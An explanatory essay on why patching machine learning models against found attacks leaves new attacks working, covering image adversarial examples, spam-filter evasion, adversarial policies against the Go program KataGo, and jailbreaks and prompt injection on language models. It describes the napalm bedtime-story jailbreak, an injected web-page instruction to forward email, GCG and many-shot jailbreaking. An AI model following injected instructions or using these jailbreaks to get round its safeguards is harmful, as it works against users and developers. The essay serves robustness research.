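# The whack-a-mole problem in patching machine learning models against new attacks

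## What an attack, a patch and a rejector are

The whack-a-mole problem in machine learning is that fixing a model against known attacks tends to leave it open to new ones. It is named after the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up elsewhere. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than following rules written by a programmer. So when someone finds an input on which the model fails badly, its developers rarely have a faulty line of code to correct. Instead, they collect similar inputs and either train the model on them or set up a second model to reject them. Both repairs are based on past attacks, so the next attacker can try something different.

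An attack here is an input that someone picks to make a model fail. (Attackers can also tamper with the training data, which *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) treats separately as poisoning.) A patch is any change developers make to the model or its filters in response to attacks they have found. One kind of patch is adversarial training, in which developers add attack inputs, each paired with the correct response, to the training data and train the model again. Another is a rejector (also called a detector or filter), a separate model or an extra output of the same model that refuses whatever it classifies as part of an attack. A rejector can miss an attack or refuse something harmless. The share of harmless inputs it refuses is its false positive rate.

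### Attacks on images, games and language models

The best-known attacks are on image classifiers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, that makes the model give the wrong output. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, showed a typical case in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier recognised a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, it labelled the picture guacamole with 99% confidence.

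In games, the attack is a way of playing. A policy is a rule for choosing the next move, and an adversarial policy is one trained to beat a particular opponent by drawing it into mistakes. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) demonstrated such policies in simulated robot games, including a penalty shootout between two humanoids. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained them against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. One of their policies lures KataGo into passing when the scoring rules favour the adversary. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and KataGo loses. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The policy makes only legal moves, and it loses to human amateurs.

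The two main kinds of attack on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get round the restrictions on a model's answers. In an example from Carlini's talk, a chatbot refuses to give a napalm recipe but complies when the user says their mother used to read it to them at bedtime. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that works on most of the forbidden questions in a domain. In prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model reads. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's email, and a model asked to summarise the page might follow it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this "indirect" prompt injection in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, because they use "prompt injection" more broadly.

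### Average case and worst case

KataGo beats professionals, and the cat classifier gets most photographs right. Their average-case performance, meaning how well they do on inputs from the same source as their training data, is excellent. Worst-case performance is how a model does on the most damaging input that an attacker is able to submit. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write it, for a given input x, as

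δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here f is the model and d measures how far apart two outputs are. The perturbation set C(x) contains the altered versions of x that the defence assumes an attacker may submit, for instance all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε.

Average error on test data doesn't measure the effect of worst-case changes to the inputs, so it can be low even when error under attack is high. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range between black and white, each in the direction that did the most harm, it got 99% wrong, although people can still read digits with that much distortion.

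They explain this with arithmetic. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Moving one pixel by ε changes the total only slightly, by ε times one weight. But if an attacker moves all n pixels, each in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a digit of 784 pixels and an ε of 0.25, that is 196m. Random changes of the same size largely cancel, because about as many push the total up as down.

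This is also why testing with random noise can make a model look more robust than it is. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Carlini recommends using an adversary to measure robustness, because if someone who is trying to make a model fail cannot do it, chance is unlikely to. But Schwinn and colleagues point out that an attack gives only a lower bound on δ*, so a better attacker may find something worse.

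### Out of which distribution?

Training data follow a distribution, meaning that some inputs appear often and others almost never. Vassilev and colleagues call data out-of-distribution when they come from a different time, and possibly from different conditions, than the training data. For example, photographs of snowy roads are out-of-distribution for a road-sign classifier trained on summer photographs. An out-of-distribution attack is an input that someone has chosen to make a model fail, and that is unlike the data used to train the model, including the data used in its latest patch.

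The guacamole cat looks exactly like a cat, but it is unlike the training data because it has a faint pattern over it that no camera would be likely to produce. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely hits. An input can therefore be very close to the training data, pixel by pixel, and still be of a kind that training almost never included.

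The definition includes the latest patch because each patch changes what counts as out-of-distribution. Once developers have trained a model on one sort of overlaid pattern, pictures with that pattern are no longer out-of-distribution for the repaired model, so the attacker looks for something the enlarged training data still leave out. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that learning methods for drifting data already existed, but that those methods did not let the drift depend on the classifier itself. Spammers rewrite their mail because a filter has changed, whereas snow falls regardless of whether a classifier has learned to read signs in the rain.

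### The cycle, and one spam filter's way through it

The whole process goes round in four steps:

1. Someone finds an attack that works.
2. The developers collect examples of it, and often generate variants.
3. They retrain the model on the examples, or add a rejector that recognises them.
4. An attacker searches the repaired system for an input that still works, and a success there starts the next round.

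How good the patch looks depends on what the developers test it with. They may use a fixed test set, which is a list of known attacks collected before the defence was built. They then report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted. An adaptive attacker, who designs attacks against the current defence, can get a very different rate on the same system. Biggio and Roli call the cycle of attacks and patches reactive, since each side learns from what the other did last. They recommend a proactive version in which the designers play the attacker themselves and repeat the cycle before release. The designers can then find attacks before real attackers do, but this does not obviously change whether the list of attacks runs out.

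Spam filtering is the oldest well-documented case, and a spam filter is a rejector. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, by Fawcett, described the tricks spammers used in the early 2000s. We can imagine a single filter facing these tricks one after another.

In the first round, the filter looks for giveaway phrases, first in subject lines, such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and then in the body, such as "viagra". Spammers start writing "v.ia.g.ra" or putting meaningless formatting tags in the middle of words, so that the filter no longer finds the word but the reader still sees it.

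For the second round, the filter's owners make it strip out stray punctuation and bogus tags and count them as further evidence of spam. They also let it learn from word statistics. A naive Bayes filter, the standard type, weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Disguising words tends to backfire against such a filter. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that "Viagra" marked a message as spam with a probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" with 0.9998, since hardly anyone but a spammer writes the misspelling. But spammers can leave the bad words unchanged and lower the total by adding words typical of legitimate mail.

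Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much padding this takes, using filters trained on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users. A spammer without any access to a naive Bayes filter could get half of the blocked spam past it by adding 112 well-chosen words. A spammer who could send the filter test messages needed only 29 words, but finding them took about 62,000 tests.

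The third round is retraining on the padded mail. Before retraining, padding cut the amount of spam that Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on the word list. Afterwards, the filter blocked at least as much padded spam as it had originally blocked unpadded spam. Retraining therefore fixed what they call the good word attack, at least for those lists. This makes the attack a fair example of a patch region, a family of related attacks that a single repair stops. The experiment did not reach step four, because no spammer looked for new words to use against the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek say the outcome depends on whether the spammer or the filter is quicker, and that they "assume (and hope!)" it is the filter.

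### From spam to deep networks

At the time, Fawcett thought spammers would sooner or later evade any new filter, while Graham, whose own filter was catching over 99.7% of spam, thought the filters were winning. Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest as a formal game that penalizes the filter for its mistakes and the spammer for each change to a message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in their test collection, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A filter that predicted how the spammer would change each message missed 93. But this filter had to be given the spammer's penalties and strategy, and the spammer did not know it was in use.

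They also ran the game for more rounds, and it never settled. Spammers padded their mail with the best "good" words, so the next filter stopped treating those words as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammers dropped them. The filter after that was trained on spam without those words, so it counted them as good again, and the spammers went back to using them. These filters lacked retention, the property that a later patch does not reopen attacks that earlier ones had closed. This is probably due in large part to training each new model on only the latest round of mail.

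Real spam kept changing rather than simply going in circles. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005. Filters learned to extract the text, spammers added visual noise to stop them, and researchers built detectors that analyzed the image's appearance. Image spam then declined, but spammers kept inventing other tricks.

Biggio and Roli tell this history partly to correct many researchers' belief that the field began in 2014, when attacks on deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition, began to draw wide attention. Szegedy and colleagues had coined the term "adversarial examples" for these attacks in December 2013. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of very different photographs,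 the network labelled all the altered versions "ostrich". Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained on other data, so an attacker may not need access to the target network.

A patch followed almost at once. Goodfellow and colleagues found a fast way to make adversarial examples and used it for adversarial training, generating new attacks on the current model at every step. This amounts to minimising the worst-case error within the perturbation set. A network's error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4% on the attacks that still worked. Many more defences came out over the next decade. Schwinn and colleagues judge that later tests found flaws in most of the improvised ones, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defence was released.

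### One opening is enough

The attack surface is the set of all inputs an attacker can submit, and it is usually enormous. Even a 784-pixel image in pure black and white can take about 10^236 forms. The defender has to get every input right, or at least every one that could do harm, while the attacker needs only one that works. One successful attack proves that a model can fail, but a search that finds no attacks doesn't prove the model is safe, because the search may have been poor.

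Attackers also have constraints. A spam message must still sell something after it has been padded and misspelled, and in Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer gives up on a message when changing it costs more than getting it through would earn. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages a reasonable expense for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. These costs depend on the tools available. Graham expected filters to hold partly because software could not rephrase a sales pitch in neutral language ("It would take AI to do that"), but language models now do it cheaply.

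We can ask of any patch whether it will end the cycle of attacks and patches, and whether each round costs the attacker more than the last. The cycle ends only if the patches close every opening an attacker can use and keep the old ones closed. A defence that doesn't end the cycle can still be worth having, because a spammer will stop sending a message that costs more than it brings in.

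## Why retraining on found attacks leaves others working

Developers who retrain a model on attacks may want it to get a list of known attacks right, or to get every input in a perturbation set right, including those nobody has found yet. Both count as adversarial training, but a model can get every attack on the list right and still fail on most of the set.

### Two training objectives

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its outputs, so as to make a loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the model's output for an input x is from the correct answer y. Suppose the original data contain N inputs x₁ to x_N with answers y₁ to y_N, and the developers have found k attacks a₁ to a_k with correct answers b₁ to b_k. List training minimises the average loss over all of them:

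min over θ of [ L(θ, x₁, y₁) + … + L(θ, x_N, y_N) + L(θ, a₁, b₁) + … + L(θ, a_k, b_k) ] / (N + k)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a different objective, usually called min-max training:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x̃, y), over all x̃ in C(x) ]

Here E is the average over examples from the data distribution, and C(x) is the perturbation set, as before. Instead of using a fixed list of attacks, the training program searches C(x) for the altered version of each example that currently does the most harm, and trains on that. It has to search again at every step because changing the parameters can change which version is worst. If the final loss is close to zero, practically no attack in the set works, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas a low loss on the list covers only the k attacks on it.

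Training changes the parameters in whatever way lowers the loss, and lowering the loss on a list of found attacks doesn't require changing how the model treats other inputs. If every jailbreak on the list wraps a request for a dangerous recipe in a bedtime story, a language model could get all of them right by learning to refuse recipes that come with bedtime stories, without learning which recipes are dangerous. The same request inside a film script might still work.

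### A worked example

A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features like the one that told 3s from 7s, makes this easy to count. Suppose it answers "yes" if the total is above zero, and that for one input the total is 2 and the right answer is "yes". Suppose also that 1,000 of the features are unrelated to the right answer and are all zero in this input, but that each has ended up with a weight of 0.01. Lowering one of these features by one unit reduces the total by 0.01, so lowering 200 of them by one unit each brings the total to zero and changes the answer to "no".

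The developers find this attack and patch the classifier by setting those 200 weights to zero, so the attack no longer has any effect. But 800 other irrelevant features keep their old weights, so four more attacks, each using a separate set of 200 of these features, work as well as they did before the patch.

After five such patches the weights run out and the cycle ends, but this assumes that each patch removes all 200 weights the attack used. To get the listed attack right, the classifier only needs a total above zero, so setting a single weight to zero is enough. The attacker could then swap that feature for any of the 800 that the attack had not used. Common loss functions reward a wider margin, so real training would go further, but they don't require it to remove all 200 weights. There are more than 10^215 ways to choose 200 features out of 1,000, which is too many to list.

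Suppose min-max training uses a perturbation set in which the attacker may change any 200 of the irrelevant features by up to one unit each. The worst attack always uses the 200 features with the largest weights. Setting 200 weights to zero doesn't help, because there is an equally bad attack among the other 800 features. The worst-case loss falls only if all the weights shrink. If they shrink to 0.005, the worst attack lowers the total by only 1, and every one of the 10^215 attacks fails. However, an attacker who can change features by two units lowers the total by 2 again, and the answer flips. The protection depends on the attacker staying inside or near the set.

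### From one step to many

Real networks are not linear, so finding the worst input in C(x) is a hard search problem, and early adversarial training did it crudely. The fast method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full amount ε in a single step. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on these single-step attacks with a large ε, the networks overfitted to them. The method produces such a narrow range of inputs that a network can learn to handle those in particular, and the resulting networks had no resistance to attacks that take several steps. (With a small ε, single-step attacks come close to the worst case and are reasonable to train on.)

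The attack with several steps is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Work out in which direction each pixel should move to raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small step that way.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

To test whether PGD gets close to the worst input, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

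"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes training networks on projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, using 40 steps for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 7 steps for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range on MNIST and by up to 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack on the trained network | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
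|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Single step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD with more steps (and, on MNIST, more starting points) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

For comparison, single-step attacks cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%. Min-max training worked very well on digits and was about half successful on photographs. In both cases, accuracy fell somewhat when the attack searched for longer than it had in training, but it did not collapse.

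Adversarially trained networks have mixed results outside the perturbation set used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than the 30% used in training. But the same network held up fairly well when Mądry and colleagues limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel, which it had not trained for. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example in which an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained ones managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog isn't designed to fool a network, but it changes pixels by far more than 8 levels. The paper also reports that adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of corruption tested, so the fog result is not typical.

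### Where the benchmark stands

RobustBench is also the standard leaderboard for such defences. It scores each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks run against the network itself, and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. The best entry for CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8 levels per pixel is a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It classifies 73.71% of pictures correctly under attack and 93.68% without one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it in first place in June 2026.

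*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a network called MeanSparse first, with 75.28% accuracy under attack, whereas the leaderboard by Croce and colleagues ranks it second, with 73.10%. The scores probably differ because Bunzel reports accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard test, while the leaderboard uses the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. If so, an attack outside the standard test lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by about two more points.

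Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 pictures has risen from about 46% to about 74% since 2017, which is real but slow progress on a fixed and very small problem. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. Developers who expect few attacks may reasonably decide that the added robustness isn't worth this loss of accuracy.

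### What more data and bigger networks buy

Part of the difficulty is that robust classification is harder to learn. Mądry and colleagues point out that a boundary separating two classes of pictures can be simple, while one that also keeps its distance from every picture has to bend around them all. Small networks in their experiments couldn't represent such a boundary. When trained on PGD attacks, they gave the same answer to everything, although the same networks learned well from ordinary pictures.

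Training a model to resist attacks also takes more data than training it only to be accurate. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their model, the examples in each of two classes are scattered randomly around that class's central point in d dimensions. A single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that withstands small changes to every coordinate takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of d. An input with a million dimensions would need about a thousand times as many examples. The result shows that the gap can be large, but it doesn't establish the size of the gap for photographs, which don't follow this model.

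Bartoldson and colleagues measured it for photographs. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted the results with a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is now the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The two fractions shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are. They used the formula to divide a training budget between a larger network and more pictures, which helped them beat the previous record by three points. The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack levels off at around 90%, and that getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. Their record network took somewhat more than 10^21, so the remaining sixteen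 points or so would take up to a billion times as much computation.

The figure is 90% rather than 100% because the attack changed roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues showed some of the altered pictures to people, who also got only about 90% right. In one example, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse. This is somewhat good news for the defender, because a network at 90% would be about as robust as a person, and the remaining gap would be due to flaws in the benchmark. But the study was small, and the billionfold increase in computation is still out of reach without better methods.

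### Scaling adversarial training in language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied whether attackers or defenders of language models gain more as both use more computation. They tested models with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Their main attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a message and keeps swapping tokens to raise the loss. In each round of adversarial training, they ran the attack on the current model, added 200 new attacks to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacks and ordinary messages. Renewing the pool in this way makes the method closer to min-max training than training on a fixed list would be.

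Adversarial training worked against the attack used in training. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Increasing model size alone was a much less reliable defense. Without adversarial training, one spam classifier was easier to attack than another with a fiftieth as many parameters.

Howe and colleagues then worked out how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model that has had a given amount of adversarial training. For every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs, which favours the attacker. However, the larger the model, the more computation the attacker needed relative to the defender. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently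 large model will eventually take more computation than defending it. This is probably the most encouraging result for adversarial training in language models, but it is extrapolated from models that are small by current standards and assumes that the attacker sticks to the kind of attack used in training.

Models trained on GCG, which adds a string of gibberish to the end of a message, also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that adds text in the same place. When the attacker put the string 90% of the way through the message instead, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the string went at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. The models seem to have learned partly where to expect the gibberish, which would hardly matter to a human reader. Position is close to the kind of surface feature that models can learn from training on a list of known attacks,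 although the larger models did learn something more general.

A later study, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), measured how much computation several quite different attacks need to jailbreak a model on half of a set of harmful requests. Going from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion in the same family raised the computation needed for GCG 20-fold. The increase was only 2.8-fold for trying ready-made templates, such as role-play or putting the request in code, and ten tries with templates still worked on 94% of requests. The smaller increase matters more because an attacker can choose whichever attack needs the least computation.

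Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared a 4-billion-parameter model with a version that had extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. The success rate within ten steps fell from 98% to 75% for an attack that rewrites its prompts in ordinary language, and from 86% to 83% for the templates. For GCG, whose strings don't resemble ordinary language, it rose from 36% to 67%. They attribute this to the mismatch between the training attacks and GCG. The patch seems to have made GCG more effective in this case, but one pair of models isn't much evidence that safety training generally makes other attacks easier.

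### Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking, a very simple attack, is the clearest example of the difference between making a jailbreak harder and stopping it. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues filled a prompt with many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and put the real harmful question at the end. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, so with enough examples they answer it.

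The effect follows a power law. Let n be the number of examples, and let the model's resistance be the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the harmful answer, so that a lower number means a more likely answer. Leaving out a constant, we have

resistance = C × n^(−α)

This is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. C sets how high the line starts, and α sets how steeply it falls. Anil and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good answers, increased C but left α about the same, so the line moved up but stayed about as steep.

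Suppose fine-tuning doubles C, and α is 0.5. An attacker can bring the resistance back down to its old level by using four times as many examples, since 4^(−0.5) is one half. Fine-tuning therefore lengthens the attack by the same factor whether it used to take 10 examples or 100. Only a smaller α would make each further example less useful. The attack keeps working as long as the longer prompt fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, and context windows have been growing.

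In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) combined fine-tuning on many-shot attacks with cleaning up the markers that make the invented exchanges look real. Each measure helped a little on its own, and together they made the attack much less effective without noticeably harming ordinary conversation. This suggests that developers may be able to largely prevent many-shot jailbreaking, even though general safety training doesn't.

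### Fort's argument against brute force

Stanislav Fort, who works on adversarial robustness in computer vision, argued in 2024 that adversarial training is the wrong kind of solution. Like Szegedy and colleagues, he starts from failures that random testing rarely finds but that an attacker can find near any image. He sees adversarial training as removing these failures one by one, which can't keep up because the number of possible failures grows enormously with image resolution and the number of classes. He concedes that adversarial training has given image classifiers some real robustness, but he would not say the same of the guardrails on language models.

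Bunzel's figures fit the point about classes. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but fall into a hundred classes instead of ten. Under the same attacks, robust networks average 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100. Some of the gap exists because CIFAR-100 is harder even without an attacker, but the networks also lose a larger share of their accuracy to the attacks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, later estimated the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. Most of these images look like noise to people, and the dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the "cat" images filled about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for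 real photographs of a class. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every point in it, so every picture of a dog has a "cat" image a short distance away. For the most robust networks, the dimension was about 250.

The drop from 3,060 to 250 is a problem for the strict version of Fort's argument. If adversarial training only removed failures one at a time, it could hardly have eliminated so many dimensions, which these networks weren't specifically trained to do. Min-max training evidently generalises from the attacks it finds to many others, as it did in the linear example. But volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension, so the difference between 250 and 10 still leaves room for a huge number of images that a network confidently calls a cat and a person doesn't. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the current method reduces the remaining failures very slowly.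 Fort's argument holds up better as a claim about how much work adversarial training takes than about what it can do in principle.

Fort also proposed an alternative that combines a network's predictions for the same picture at several resolutions, with some random noise added. He reported robustness as good as the best existing defences or better, for a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Jie Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the noise and the way the predictions were combined mostly hid the gradients that attacks rely on. Once they adapted their attacks to this, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 11%. Croce and colleagues keep randomised defences off their leaderboard because such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. The top-ranked networks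 still come from adversarial training.

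## Repeated retraining in Go programs

Repeated retraining should have a better chance of working in Go than in image classifiers or language models, because Go gives the defender several advantages they lack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) lists four of them. The best Go programs play far better than any person, so lack of skill shouldn't be the problem. An attacker can make only legal moves, and there are at most 362 of them on any turn, counting a pass. Go is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A program that learns to withstand a trick has therefore become better at Go, whereas robust image classifiers tend to lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. Finally, the main weakness of KataGo, the program studied in the paper, is easy to explain to a beginner.

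### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

In the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. KataGo could make the ring safe by capturing the doomed group, but it plays elsewhere while the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures the whole ring. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still rates itself the likely winner many moves after the ring is beyond saving. A human amateur would almost always capture the small group in time.

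David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network has learned to count liberties in a way that works for groups shaped like branching trees but not for groups that close into a loop. In a discussion of the essay *Go has been un-solved*, Wu noted that KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one.

Wang and colleagues found this weakness by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. KataGo learned by self-play, in which the same network plays both sides, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo that no longer learned. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so an attacker has to be able to run the network but doesn't need to see its weights. An adversary that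 loses every game learns little, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and gave it stronger opponents as it improved.

The researchers' first adversary won by luring KataGo into passing too early. They patched this with a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside its own secure territory. The patched program played about as well as before, but the next adversary they trained found a new attack, the cyclic attack. Finding the passing trick took 20 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics chip), and finding the cyclic attack took about 2,200. The difference overstates how much the patch helped, because the passing trick only worked when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all.

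The researchers measure how far KataGo looks ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the original cyclic adversary won 97% of games against it. With ten million visits, the adversary still won 72%. The *Human games* page of the researchers' website describes how Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, used the same attack to beat one of the strongest programs on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games.

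### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. He later added other ring positions that online Go players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays each position out against itself, so it can also learn from the positions that follow.

Retraining worked against the original attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games without looking ahead. But when Wang and colleagues resumed the adversary's training against the May 2023 network, the adversary won 47% of games even with KataGo searching at 4,096 visits per move.

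Tseng and colleagues then attacked the network of December 2023, which had been through a full year of this training. One new adversary used rings and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another won 91% at 512 visits with a quite different method, which they call the gift attack. The victim makes a pointless move that gives the adversary two stones. The victim then needs to capture one stone in return, but the adversary has arranged the stones so that this capture would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which Go forbids. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, and a person would avoid the trap by not giving the stones away.

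Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's from 91% to 0%. The repair also took effect faster than the one for the original attack, which had needed several hundred million training steps.

Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days to get past this patch. It now drew KataGo into a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It also beat older versions of KataGo, so the weakness existed before the patch, and a year and a half of training on other rings hadn't removed it.

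### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's additions made up a tiny part of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues used a more intensive method, starting from the KataGo network that had lost 97% of its games. In each of nine rounds, they first retrained the network, which played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they trained the adversary to beat the updated network. This resembles min-max training, except that the search for new attacks happens once a round rather than at every step.

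Each repair worked well against the latest attack. With 256 visits, the victim soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it was training on. But it rarely reached 100%, even with much longer training, and it remained easy to beat when it hardly looked ahead.

The victim also kept beating all the earlier adversaries, unlike the spam filters that became vulnerable to old attacks again. The games from every earlier round stayed in its training data. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but they think it helped the victim retain its defenses.

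The researchers tested the final victim by training the adversary for a ninth time, longer than in most rounds. The adversary won 59% of games against the victim at 4,096 visits per move and 42% at 65,536. They also trained a fresh adversary, starting from a version saved before the original one had discovered rings, and didn't let it practise against the victims from earlier rounds. It still found a ring attack and won 81% of games against the victim at 512 visits, although its training took less than 5% as much computation as the victim's. The fresh adversary used slightly more search than the victim, 600 visits per move, but that can't be the main reason it won, because it still won 13% of games without any search.

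However, the fresh adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Another, trained from the original cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. This is probably the best result for the defence. Both adversaries stopped improving, whereas the original had quickly gone from beating KataGo at low visits to beating it at high ones. An outsider with the same method and a similar budget would probably have failed against this victim when the victim searched deeply.

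The victim still had an exploitable weakness, since the ninth adversary won 42% of games when the victim had sixteen times as many visits. A stalled training run is weak evidence that no weakness exists, because the original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked.

The hardened victim lost 66% of its games against the unhardened KataGo at 4,096 visits. Hardening had reduced some of its ordinary strength, though robustness in Go does not require such a loss. The victim still played well above human level.

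### Changing the network

The cyclic attack also works against several other strong Go programs, which suggests that the weakness has a common cause. These programs use, or probably use, convolutional networks, which build up their evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, so this type of network was an obvious candidate. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large groups.

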